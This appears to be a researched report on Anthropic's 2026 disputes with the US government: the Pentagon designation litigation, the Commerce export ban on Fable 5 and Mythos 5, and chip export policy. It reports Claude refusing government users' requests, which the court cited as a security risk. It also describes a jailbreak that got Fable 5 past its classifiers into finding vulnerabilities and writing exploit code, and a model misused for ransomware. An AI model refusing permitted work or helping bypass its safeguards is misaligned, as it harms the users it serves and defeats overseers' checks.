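Judge Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had violated the separation of powers by ordering every agency to stop using the company's products. Anthropic had mentioned four procurement laws only in passing, and under Supreme Court precedent, a president who exceeds his authority under a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. She instead blocked agencies from carrying out the order because Trump had issued it to punish speech and had not provided due process. She did not hold that presidents lack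 the power to tell agencies which software to avoid.

Anthropic also lost some claims against individual agencies. It had argued that agencies imposed unlawful sanctions when they cut it off, and it won that claim against nine, including the Pentagon, the Treasury and the State Department. Five others, including NASA and the Department of Commerce, had taken only provisional steps, so Judge Lin ruled for them on the sanctions claim but against them on the constitutional ones. Four bodies that had done nothing, including the Federal Reserve Board and the Social Security Administration, won on every claim.

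Gellis and Masnick (2026) reported in *supply chain risk* that Anthropic still received all the relief it wanted, a permanent injunction and an order canceling the Pentagon's action. The government asked for a seven-day delay, but Judge Lin refused, noting that it had complied with her earlier injunction for five months without identifying any harm.

### The D.C. Circuit case

In March, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the Section 4713 designation while the court considered the case. Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused on 8 April, in an unsigned order listed in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse docket. None recorded a dissent. They called the legal questions "novel and difficult", found little precedent, and compared the harm to each side without deciding who was right.

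The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably lose money it could never recover. But they saw no sign that the government had scared it out of speaking, and Amodei had said that the designation would not affect the "vast majority" of customers. The dispute may have helped the company's sales, since Amodei had told employees that the public saw them as heroes and that Claude was second in the App Store. Suspending the designation, however, would have made the military keep an unwanted supplier during a war. The judges agreed to hear the case quickly and asked both sides whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them.

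At the hearing on 19 May, Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box". Henderson disagreed, describing Hegseth's decision as "a spectacular overreach" and saying she saw no evidence of malice by Anthropic. The judges also discussed whether the Pentagon could have used less intrusive measures, according to Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review*.

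Anthropic had asked the Pentagon to reconsider and received an answer by 4 June. It filed a second petition, which the court combined with the first, and both sides wrote further briefs. Anthropic filed the last brief on 3 August, the day before it announced Cuéllar's appointment. When he took the job, the company had only preliminary rulings, a win in California and a loss in Washington.

#### The majority's reasons

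Katsas wrote the opinion of 25 September and Rao joined it. They held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its view that using Claude was a security risk. Anthropic admitted that it builds restrictions into the model, and these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether Anthropic's contract terms barred Claude's use in an overseas military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform as needed.

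The majority saw a risk in features that Anthropic describes openly. Katsas explained that Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written constitution, and he quoted Amodei's statement that this gives the model an "identity, character, values, and personality". A commander might reasonably worry about relying on a tool trained to weigh values such as privacy against a user's request, even if no one at Anthropic intends sabotage.

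The facts support this argument less than the opinion suggests. The refusals at the CDC came from the commercial model, not from Claude Gov, whose monitoring tool could not intervene. The two disputed limits existed only in the contract, and Amodei had confirmed that Anthropic accepted Claude's use in the overseas operation. However, Claude Gov shares some of the commercial model's training, so the Pentagon could not rule out an unexpected refusal.

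On the constitutional claims, Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic that it was excluded and why, then given it a fair chance to object. Section 4713 lets an agency delay notice when national security requires immediate action. Katsas also held that the exclusion was based on Anthropic's refusal to accept an essential contract term, "not based on the company's support for greater governmental regulation of AI technology".

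The majority thought Hegseth was the right person to weigh the risks of a new technology. It concluded that he "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the procurement law or the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

#### Judge Henderson's dissent

Henderson sided with Anthropic. The Clearinghouse's summary of her dissent almost certainly omits the word "not" where it describes her as arguing that Anthropic "did fall within" the law's definition of a supply chain risk. That was the majority's position, and it would have been a reason to vote with Katsas and Rao. Her remarks in May also suggest an error in the summary, because she could find no malice in the company's conduct and thought the Pentagon had not supported its claims.

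Her objection is close to Judge Lin's. If the law is about people who might sabotage or maliciously alter a product, the Pentagon needs some evidence of bad intent, and an open disagreement over a contract is not such evidence. The majority could reply that "otherwise manipulate" covers more than malicious acts. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's words pointed to a different kind of threat.

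### Where the disagreement came from

The different statutes explain part of the split. Judge Lin gave weight to the word "adversary", which does not appear in the definition in Section 4713. The law before the D.C. Circuit also expressly allows late notice in an emergency. A judge could therefore consistently strike down one designation and uphold the other.

The courts also reviewed different measures. Judge Lin reviewed Trump's order and Hegseth's ban, which contained the most hostile language and went furthest beyond any security need. The D.C. Circuit reviewed the exclusion from Pentagon procurement, which was the easiest measure to defend. This doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because Judge Lin also found retaliation in the formal designation papers.

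Both courts considered the contract talks, the refused prompts and the question about the overseas operation. Judge Lin examined the Pentagon's reasons in more detail and had Michael's hopeful email of 4 March, but the important difference was what each court thought the evidence had to prove. Lin looked for a reason to expect secret sabotage and found none. Katsas and Rao asked whether the Pentagon could reasonably doubt that Claude would follow instructions, which is a much easier standard to meet. Once they had adopted it, they settled much of what remained by deferring to the military.

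The constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile, because the First and Fifth Amendments apply equally in both courts. Judge Lin held that the contract refusal alone would not have led to the measures, while the majority held that the refusal was the reason for them. But the two courts may not have been discussing quite the same speech. In the passage quoted above, Katsas denied that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for supporting AI regulation. Judge Lin's ruling was mainly about Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon during the contract dispute.

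The D.C. Circuit's own rulings on notice are also in tension. The panel accepted a chance to object after the fact, five weeks after the same court had required advance notice for Hesai. Urgency could distinguish the cases, but that explanation is weak because the Pentagon wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months.

Party loyalty does not neatly explain the result. President Biden appointed Judge Lin, and Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, but George H.W. Bush, another Republican, appointed Henderson.

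The D.C. Circuit's opinion lists fifteen outside briefs supporting Anthropic and one supporting the Pentagon. Anthropic's supporters included former military leaders, Catholic theologians and employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google. The brief supporting the Pentagon was by Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that former Trump officials founded.

Thayer (2026) defended the Pentagon again after Judge Lin's decision, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He agreed with her that invoking national security cannot end judicial review, but thought she had given too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a critical supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which Judge Lin said it was free to do. It is a weaker reason to call the supplier a potential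 saboteur, and it cannot explain why the housing finance agency had to stop using Claude.

### What the rulings mean for contractors

The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include Anthropic's shareholders Google and Amazon, objected on behalf of companies that sell to the government. It had joined TechNet and two other associations in supporting Anthropic's petition through TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026). After the April order, its chief executive, Matt Schruers, had warned of "substantial business uncertainty", as quoted in the Associated Press article *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*.

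CCIA repeated its concern on the day of the September ruling in a statement, *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute* (Jones, 2026). A week later, CCIA argued in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the court had widened the range of conduct that can count as a supply chain risk and left contractors unsure where they stood.

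Even a company with no stake in Anthropic could reasonably share this concern. Many software suppliers restrict how customers use their products, and many products refuse certain commands by design. If a restriction plus a contract dispute can amount to a supply chain risk, a supplier cannot easily tell when hard bargaining could get it blacklisted. The majority's reasoning may apply more narrowly in practice, since it relied on the particular unpredictability of AI models and on a dispute during an active military operation, but later cases would have to settle that.

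### What is forbidden now

Both final rulings apply because they concern different measures. The Section 4713 designation remains in force, so the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it on Pentagon work. MeriTalk, a government technology publication, described the same restriction on defense contracts after the April order.

A defense contractor may still use Claude in its work for other customers. The D.C. Circuit noted in April that the Pentagon had not prohibited this. Hegseth's original post had banned such use, but Judge Lin's ruling removed that ban along with the Section 3252 designation. She also stopped the agencies that had acted on Trump's order from enforcing it. Civilian agencies can therefore buy Claude but don't have to, and any agency may end a contract for lawful reasons.

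Anthropic's victory over the Section 3252 designation changes little for the Pentagon, because the other designation imposes many of the same restrictions and also applies beyond national security systems. The California ruling matters most to civilian agencies and to companies with both military and private customers.

### The pending appeals

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing, either by the same panel or by all the court's active judges (en banc). Anthropic argued that the majority gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, according to *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) on Bot Mutiny, an anonymous blog that quotes the petition. It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required and that the ruling conflicted with precedent and with Judge Lin's decision.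 It warned that the ruling could expose other American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

The D.C. Circuit had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. These cases are some evidence that the court is willing to step in, but three is a small sample, and appeals courts grant few such requests. A majority of the active judges would have to vote for a rehearing. That vote would normally cancel the panel's judgment, but the Pentagon's designation would stay in force unless the court also suspended it.

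It is unclear whether the government has appealed Judge Lin's August judgment. The government normally has 60 days to appeal a civil judgment, and its request for a seven-day delay suggests that it was at least considering an appeal. Its April appeal challenged only the preliminary injunction, which a permanent injunction has since replaced. If the Ninth Circuit reviews the August judgment, the D.C. Circuit's ruling will not bind it, although the government could cite that ruling.

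## The temporary export ban on Anthropic's own models

While the D.C. Circuit was still considering the Pentagon's designation, the Commerce Department also acted against Anthropic. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barred the company from giving foreigners access to its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, without a license. Axios pointed out in *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) that the government now treated Anthropic's technology as too dangerous for either itself or foreigners to use. Lutnick withdrew the order on 30 June.

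He had sent it as a private letter, so the public learned its wording from the press. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Bloomberg published a copy on 16 June, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

### What the models could do

Anthropic had released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to a small group in Project Glasswing, a program in which trusted organizations use the model to find and repair flaws in their software. It offered Fable 5 to everyone else.

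The concern behind the ban was hacking. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and "all but the most skilled human security experts". *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that the Mythos model Anthropic released in April could already find unknown flaws, even in shared code that specialists had examined for decades, and combine several into a complete attack on its own. Defenders want the same ability so they can find flaws before attackers do and repair them.

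Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block requests or answers that look like help with an attack. Anthropic also set them to block many harmless requests, so that a user who got slightly past them would get help only with routine security work. A "jailbreak" is a technique for getting past such safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behavior, while a universal one unlocks a class of dangerous behavior.

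In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that its own staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had attacked Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic added that somebody probably would find one eventually, and that it had warned of this at launch.

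### From Amazon's report to the order

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic disclosed this on 30 June. On the night of the order, the company had mentioned only a few minor, already known flaws.

Anthropic also tested other models on the same material and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested could write the same exploit code, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and thought the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic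 had given her the report, but she judged the document itself rather than the company's description of it.

Accounts of how the finding reached the White House rely mostly on unnamed sources. Two people familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on 11 June in a call with White House officials about another subject. The officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy reportedly told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's. Axios' sources said that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning. Amazon declined to discuss any of this.

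Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reported. He would not confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns. Both accounts could be true, since a call could have prompted an evaluation. But Lutnick sent his letter about a day after Jassy's reported call, which left little time for an evaluation unless it had already begun.

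Accounts of 12 June conflict. An unnamed official told Axios that the administration spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, and cited only a "national security threat". Digital Today, summarizing a Politico report, adds that Amodei took the administration's call after about an hour and a quarter. According to Tom's Hardware, Trump's adviser David Sacks publicly backed the government's version, writing on X that officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model and that Amodei declined.

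Both sides agree that the government asked for a takedown before it issued the order, and that Anthropic did not comply with the request. They disagree about how much time and information Anthropic had, and nobody outside the calls can settle this. The dispute matters because refusing to fix a demonstrated danger is much worse than refusing to recall a product within 90 minutes on an unexplained warning.

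Officials may also have had an older grievance. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organizations, many of them abroad, that would receive Mythos, and the administration approved it. The company later added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China, according to Washington Post reporting summarized by Herrera and Nolan. Other outlets named SK Telecom, which said there was "no basis" for linking it to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. That would help explain why the order also covered Mythos 5, which Anthropic had never opened to the public.

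### The order and its legal basis

The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic needed a license to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and set no end date.

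Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security uses such letters to tell a single company, in private, that it needs a license, and they take effect without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. The Commerce Department has regularly used them to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Lutnick cited two powers, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains:

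- **50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1)**, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, authorizes interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert said the department had never used this power before, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report.
- **15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b)** lets the bureau demand a license when it sees an "unacceptable risk" that an item will end up serving military intelligence in certain countries. The rule's text, which the Bureau of Industry and Security publishes, names China, Russia, Belarus and Venezuela among others.

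Reporters who saw the letter described its reasoning differently. Reuters reported that Lutnick feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Both descriptions are fair, because Lutnick named the type of risk that the regulation requires but did not explain what the models would do for a foreign intelligence service or what evidence he had. The jailbreak explanation comes from officials' remarks and from Anthropic. Lutnick's concern about China, Russia and similar countries also does not explain why the order covered Canada and Japan.

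Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions about these gaps on 18 June, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). They asked for the factual basis of the military intelligence finding and whether the department had tested other companies' models by the same standard. They also asked whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires for controls on emerging technology. Kessler partly answered a month later, when he testified that no interagency review had taken place and that an "is informed" letter does not require one. That may be right for the military intelligence rule, but the lawmakers had asked about the power to control emerging technology.

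### How using a model online can count as an export

People use Fable 5 by sending requests over the internet and receiving answers. The model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work, stay on the provider's servers, so it is not obvious that anything leaves the country when someone abroad uses the model.

American export rules cover "technology" as well as goods, meaning roughly the information someone needs to develop, produce or use an item. Releasing it to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. A typical case is a foreign engineer studying the plans for a controlled machine in a Texas office. The rule does not apply to permanent residents or naturalized citizens, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports*.

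Whether this reasoning fits an AI model depends on what exactly the company is exporting. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered three possibilities:

- **The weights** fit best, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run their own copy. But customers never receive them, so this control would affect mainly Anthropic's foreign employees.
- **The answers** might count as technology if they contain information needed for, say, a controlled hacking tool. That could justify blocking some answers. Most of what people ask Fable 5 to write has nothing to do with hacking.
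- **Access to the running model** is what the letter restricted, and here the law is least clear.

The main problem for the third theory is the department's own past advice. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau advised that letting someone use software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that companies have widely relied on these opinions, which were still on the bureau's website in June. In January, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. The bill suggests that many lawmakers thought the department lacked this power, though they sometimes legislate just to remove doubt.

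The government's best reply involves distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train a copy. If access lets a rival extract the technology, giving access might amount to releasing it. Anthropic has often warned that Chinese companies do this to its models, so it could not easily dismiss the argument. The Harvard Law Review essay counters with a comparison to ordinary software. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule on deemed exports covers source code, which people can read, "but not object code", the form that computers run. The rule excludes object code even though a skilled engineer can work backward from it to something like the source.

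Legal experts disagreed more about the strength of the case than about its novelty. Rozenshtein called the framework "facially plausible" and compared it favorably with the Pentagon's designation. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, so the courts may never decide whether he had the authority to issue it.

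### Why everyone lost access

Anthropic could not tell its foreign users from its American ones. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered, for example, a French programmer on a work visa in Chicago. People signing up for an AI service give an email address, not a nationality, and they can disguise their location cheaply, as the R Street Institute pointed out. Anthropic would have had to check every user's citizenship or residency, and the order took effect immediately. By about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone, while its other models kept working.

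Mythos 5 was a slightly different case because Anthropic knew which organizations had it. But those organizations, like Anthropic, employ foreigners. When Lutnick later restored access for some of the organizations, he had to exempt "their foreign national employees" and Anthropic's own, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Rozenshtein also saw a risk that a ban covering Anthropic's staff would shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the jailbreak.

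Anthropic's foreign customers lost access to Fable 5, a general-purpose product, and its foreign Glasswing partners lost a tool for protecting their networks. Governments and businesses abroad had been asking for Mythos since April. A press article reposted by Rep. Liccardo's office said the ban had shaken global trust in the reliability of American AI. In Seoul on 18 June, Anthropic's head of international business, Chris Cauri, told reporters he was "very confident" the models would return within days, but it took almost two weeks. On 30 June, with the controls lifted, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government about expanding Mythos 5 to its international partners.

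### The talks in Washington

Anthropic's technical staff began meeting officials by video on the day of the order. By Sunday 14 June, senior members of the team were in Washington, according to a source quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic staff to meet White House officials next week, Axios reports* (2026). A company spokesperson confirmed they met officials at the Commerce Department the next day. An unnamed source told Reuters that the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, joined them and that Lutnick was calling Anthropic regularly. Sacks wrote that weekend that the problem "should be easily resolved" and that "the ball is in Anthropic's court".

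Herrera and Nolan reported that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. According to press accounts they cite, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, and many AI security experts say that no company knows how to build those. On Wednesday Amodei and Trump sat in the same room at the G7 summit in France, with OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman beside the president. Politico reported on Thursday that the two sides were working on a deal that included a joint framework for judging how dangerous a jailbreak is. That was a more realistic aim because it allowed for some jailbreaks.

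Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also made Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The failure of the old safeguards had reportedly prompted the order, yet Anthropic wrote that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

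The government lifted the ban in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed dozens of trusted companies and partners to use Mythos 5 again, in a letter to Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown, according to GigaLaw's *Trump Administration Lifts Some Limits on Anthropic's AI Models*. The version with fewer safeguards returned first, presumably because the government could choose its users. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew all the controls, and Fable 5 was available again on 1 July. He wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported. The word "approve" was striking because Trump's executive order of 2 June had ruled out mandatory approval of new models.

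### The commitments

Lutnick's letter of 30 June listed three promises by Anthropic, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026):

- to look for security risks proactively and deal with them
- to work with the government on protocols and standards for releasing current and future models
- to tell the government about malicious activity

Anthropic published a longer list the same day:

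- **Testing before release.** Designated government partners will get expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security. They can test the models and safeguards before a broad release, with Anthropic's staff on hand to help.
- **Sharing information.** Anthropic will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, notify the government, and hand over its new safeguards for independent testing. It will share threat reports before publishing them and join a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.
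- **Joint research.** Anthropic will set up teams to work on the government's priorities and provide a "significant" amount of computing power, along with its expertise in testing models.
- **A common standard.** Anthropic will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary security and evaluation standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic described its list of promises as a mixture of existing work and new proposals. It had already been testing models with the government for nearly two years, so the list does not show how much Lutnick gained by imposing the ban. Anthropic did not specify how early it would provide access or how much computing power it would supply, and Spencer Fane's lawyers note that the terms remain undisclosed. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises, but set no criteria for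 deciding either.

Anthropic was also drafting a framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, in which it proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much they add to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much work they take to use, and how easily people can find them. Anthropic said Amazon's technique would score very low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same things.

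### Was the order justified?

Anthropic itself had supplied much of the case for the order. It had described its Mythos models as too dangerous for general release, and only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using the same abilities. If officials believed that someone had bypassed those safeguards, they had reason to act before they understood every detail. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* defends the order on this ground, arguing that the cautious course is to stop the export first and judge the technical merits later. The government can reverse a suspension after that review, but not a foreign intelligence service's use of a hacking tool.

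Unnamed officials told Axios that they also wanted to keep the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, which might take a few weeks. They believed that no other company's model had reached the level of Mythos. This explanation does not fully match Sacks' account, in which the government would lift the controls as soon as Anthropic fixed the jailbreak.

Most of the security experts who spoke publicly took Anthropic's side. More than 120 security and technology professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. Moussouris said that defenders need AI models to answer the kind of question Amazon had asked. Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, argued that criminals would ignore export rules. He told Fortune that he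 had used a less powerful Claude model that week to take over a machine with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay. His account supports Anthropic's point that Fable 5 added little, but it also suggests that Anthropic's other models can be misused.

Anthropic complained that Lutnick had acted without a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", but it did not object to the government having such a power. Amodei had argued in an essay days earlier that the government should be able to block models that outside assessment finds unacceptably risky. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under George W. Bush, made a criticism similar to Anthropic's, warning of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to Paubox.

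The case for a brief emergency pause is reasonable, but the case for keeping both models from all foreigners for weeks is much weaker, because Anthropic could show that other models produced the same results and the government never publicly answered that evidence. Officials may have had classified information that would change this assessment. Kessler said that the government makes its own assessments of the most capable models, but he did not disclose what it had found in this one.

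The order also cannot show whether the Pentagon dispute influenced Lutnick. Hegseth linked the two, celebrating the export ban and writing that each new day confirmed the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out, as Rozenshtein reported. But Hegseth did not issue the order, and Anthropic was not the only company under pressure. OpenAI at first released its next model, GPT-5.6, only to approved customers because the government had asked it to, without a public order. Since "is informed" letters are private, outsiders cannot be sure whether other developers received one.

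At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler how the government could make the next AI company cooperate with a voluntary system. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

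## The disagreement over selling AI chips to China

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, also decides which AI chips American companies may sell to China. Anthropic has publicly pressed the Trump administration for stricter chip rules since March 2025, almost a year before the Pentagon blacklisted the company. Its position has barely changed, while the administration has banned sales of one chip, allowed them again, opened the way for sales of a much stronger chip, and then tightened the rules for Chinese companies that rent chips abroad.

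### Why advanced chips matter

To train a model, developers run enormous amounts of text through it and adjust its weights a little each time. This takes thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. Running the finished model also takes chips, which read through its weights again for roughly every word of an answer. Training depends mostly on how fast a chip does arithmetic, while writing answers depends heavily on how fast it fetches numbers from memory.

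The distinction has blurred as developers have come to rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. A chip with slow arithmetic but fast memory can therefore still help improve a model.

Developers expect more computing power to produce better models because of "scaling laws", the observation that performance improves fairly predictably with model size, data and training computation. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cites research that found a 350-million-fold increase over 13 years in the computation used for notable models. Export controls work by keeping a rival on older chips while everyone else moves to newer ones. Anthropic estimated that by 2027, training could cost ten times as much on the older chips.

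### How the controls measure a chip

The main measure in US export rules is "total processing performance" (TPP), which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Chips run faster on shorter, less precise numbers, and the multiplication cancels out that advantage. Nvidia also advertises higher speeds that depend on skipping zeros, but the rules do not count those.

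Nvidia's H200, announced in 2023, performs 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, according to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, performs 148 trillion.

- H200: 989.5 × 16 = 15,832
- H20: 148 × 16 = 2,368

The H200 therefore scores almost seven times as high as the H20, but their memory bandwidths are much closer, at 4.8 and 4.0 terabytes per second respectively.

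The first controls, in October 2022, covered chips that scored at least 4,800 and also had fast connections to other chips. Nvidia kept selling to China by slowing its chips' connections. A year later the government dropped the connection test, added a lower tier for weaker chips, and required licenses for sales to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. A license requirement can still allow sales. The government normally refuses applications under a "presumption of denial," but weighs each one under "case-by-case review."

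| In force from | Test for sales to China | H20 (2,368) | H200 (15,832) |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Presumption of denial from 4,800; a lower tier from 2,400; lower limits for chips that pack more performance into a given area | Less than half the main limit and just below the lower tier | More than three times the main limit |
| April 2025 | License also needed for chips that match the H20's memory or connection speed | Needs a license | Still presumed denied |
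| January 2026 | Case-by-case review below 21,000, if memory speed is under 6.5 terabytes per second | Within both limits | Within both limits |

The H20's performance score was 32 points below the lower tier of the export controls. The government restricted the chip in April 2025 by changing what it measured, through a private notice to Nvidia of the kind it later sent Anthropic. In January 2026 it set the limits high enough to include the H200. AMD's MI325X, with a score of about 20,800, is also within those limits.

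### Anthropic's requests and the government's decisions

In a submission to the White House on 6 March 2025, Anthropic (2025) asked for controls on exports of the H20. It argued that the chip was poor for initial training but excelled at generating text, which reinforcement learning needs. It also wanted countries with a high risk of smuggling to sign agreements with the United States before hosting data centers with more than 50,000 American chips. Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* contrasted this position with those of Microsoft and Nvidia.

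The administration restricted the H20 the next month, and Anthropic praised the ban as "an important step". The company also wanted to keep and strengthen the Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system the Biden administration had issued in its last days. The rule divided countries into three tiers and let most of them buy up to 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without a license. Anthropic wanted a lower limit because smugglers could place repeated orders for just under 1,700 chips.

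Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) described smugglers who hid processors in prosthetic baby bumps and in shipments of live lobsters. Nvidia dismissed these accounts as "tall tales". In May 2025 the administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule.

In July 2025, the administration also reversed its position on the H20. Nvidia announced that month that officials had promised to grant licenses, and Trump confirmed in August that the government would take 15% of the revenue. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, published in July, welcomed much of the administration's new AI strategy but called strict export controls a crucial next step.

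Trump announced on 8 December that Nvidia could also sell the H200 to China, with 25% going to the government, according to JD Supra. The rule that followed, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect on 15 January. It applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

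Under the January rule, a seller may ship to China no more than half as many units of a chip as it has shipped to American customers, and must certify that the sales will not delay American orders. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from every shipment. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the seller must list any remote users from China, Russia and several other countries.

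Five days after the rule took effect, Dario Amodei told Bloomberg at the World Economic Forum in Davos that the sales were "crazy" and "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" (*Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’*, 2026). The comparison is strained, since China already had capable models and a growing chip industry. He made the argument more carefully in an essay that month, quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026). He wrote that China was several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity and that powerful AI would probably arrive within those years, so there was "no reason to give a giant boost" to Chinese AI companies in the meantime.

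Amodei repeated the point in July, after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that ranked above most American ones and that anyone could download. Supporters of open models blamed Anthropic for turning the administration against them. Chen (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO denies seeking open-weights ban, outlines national security priorities* that Amodei denied lobbying for a ban on open models and said his objection was to selling chips to China.

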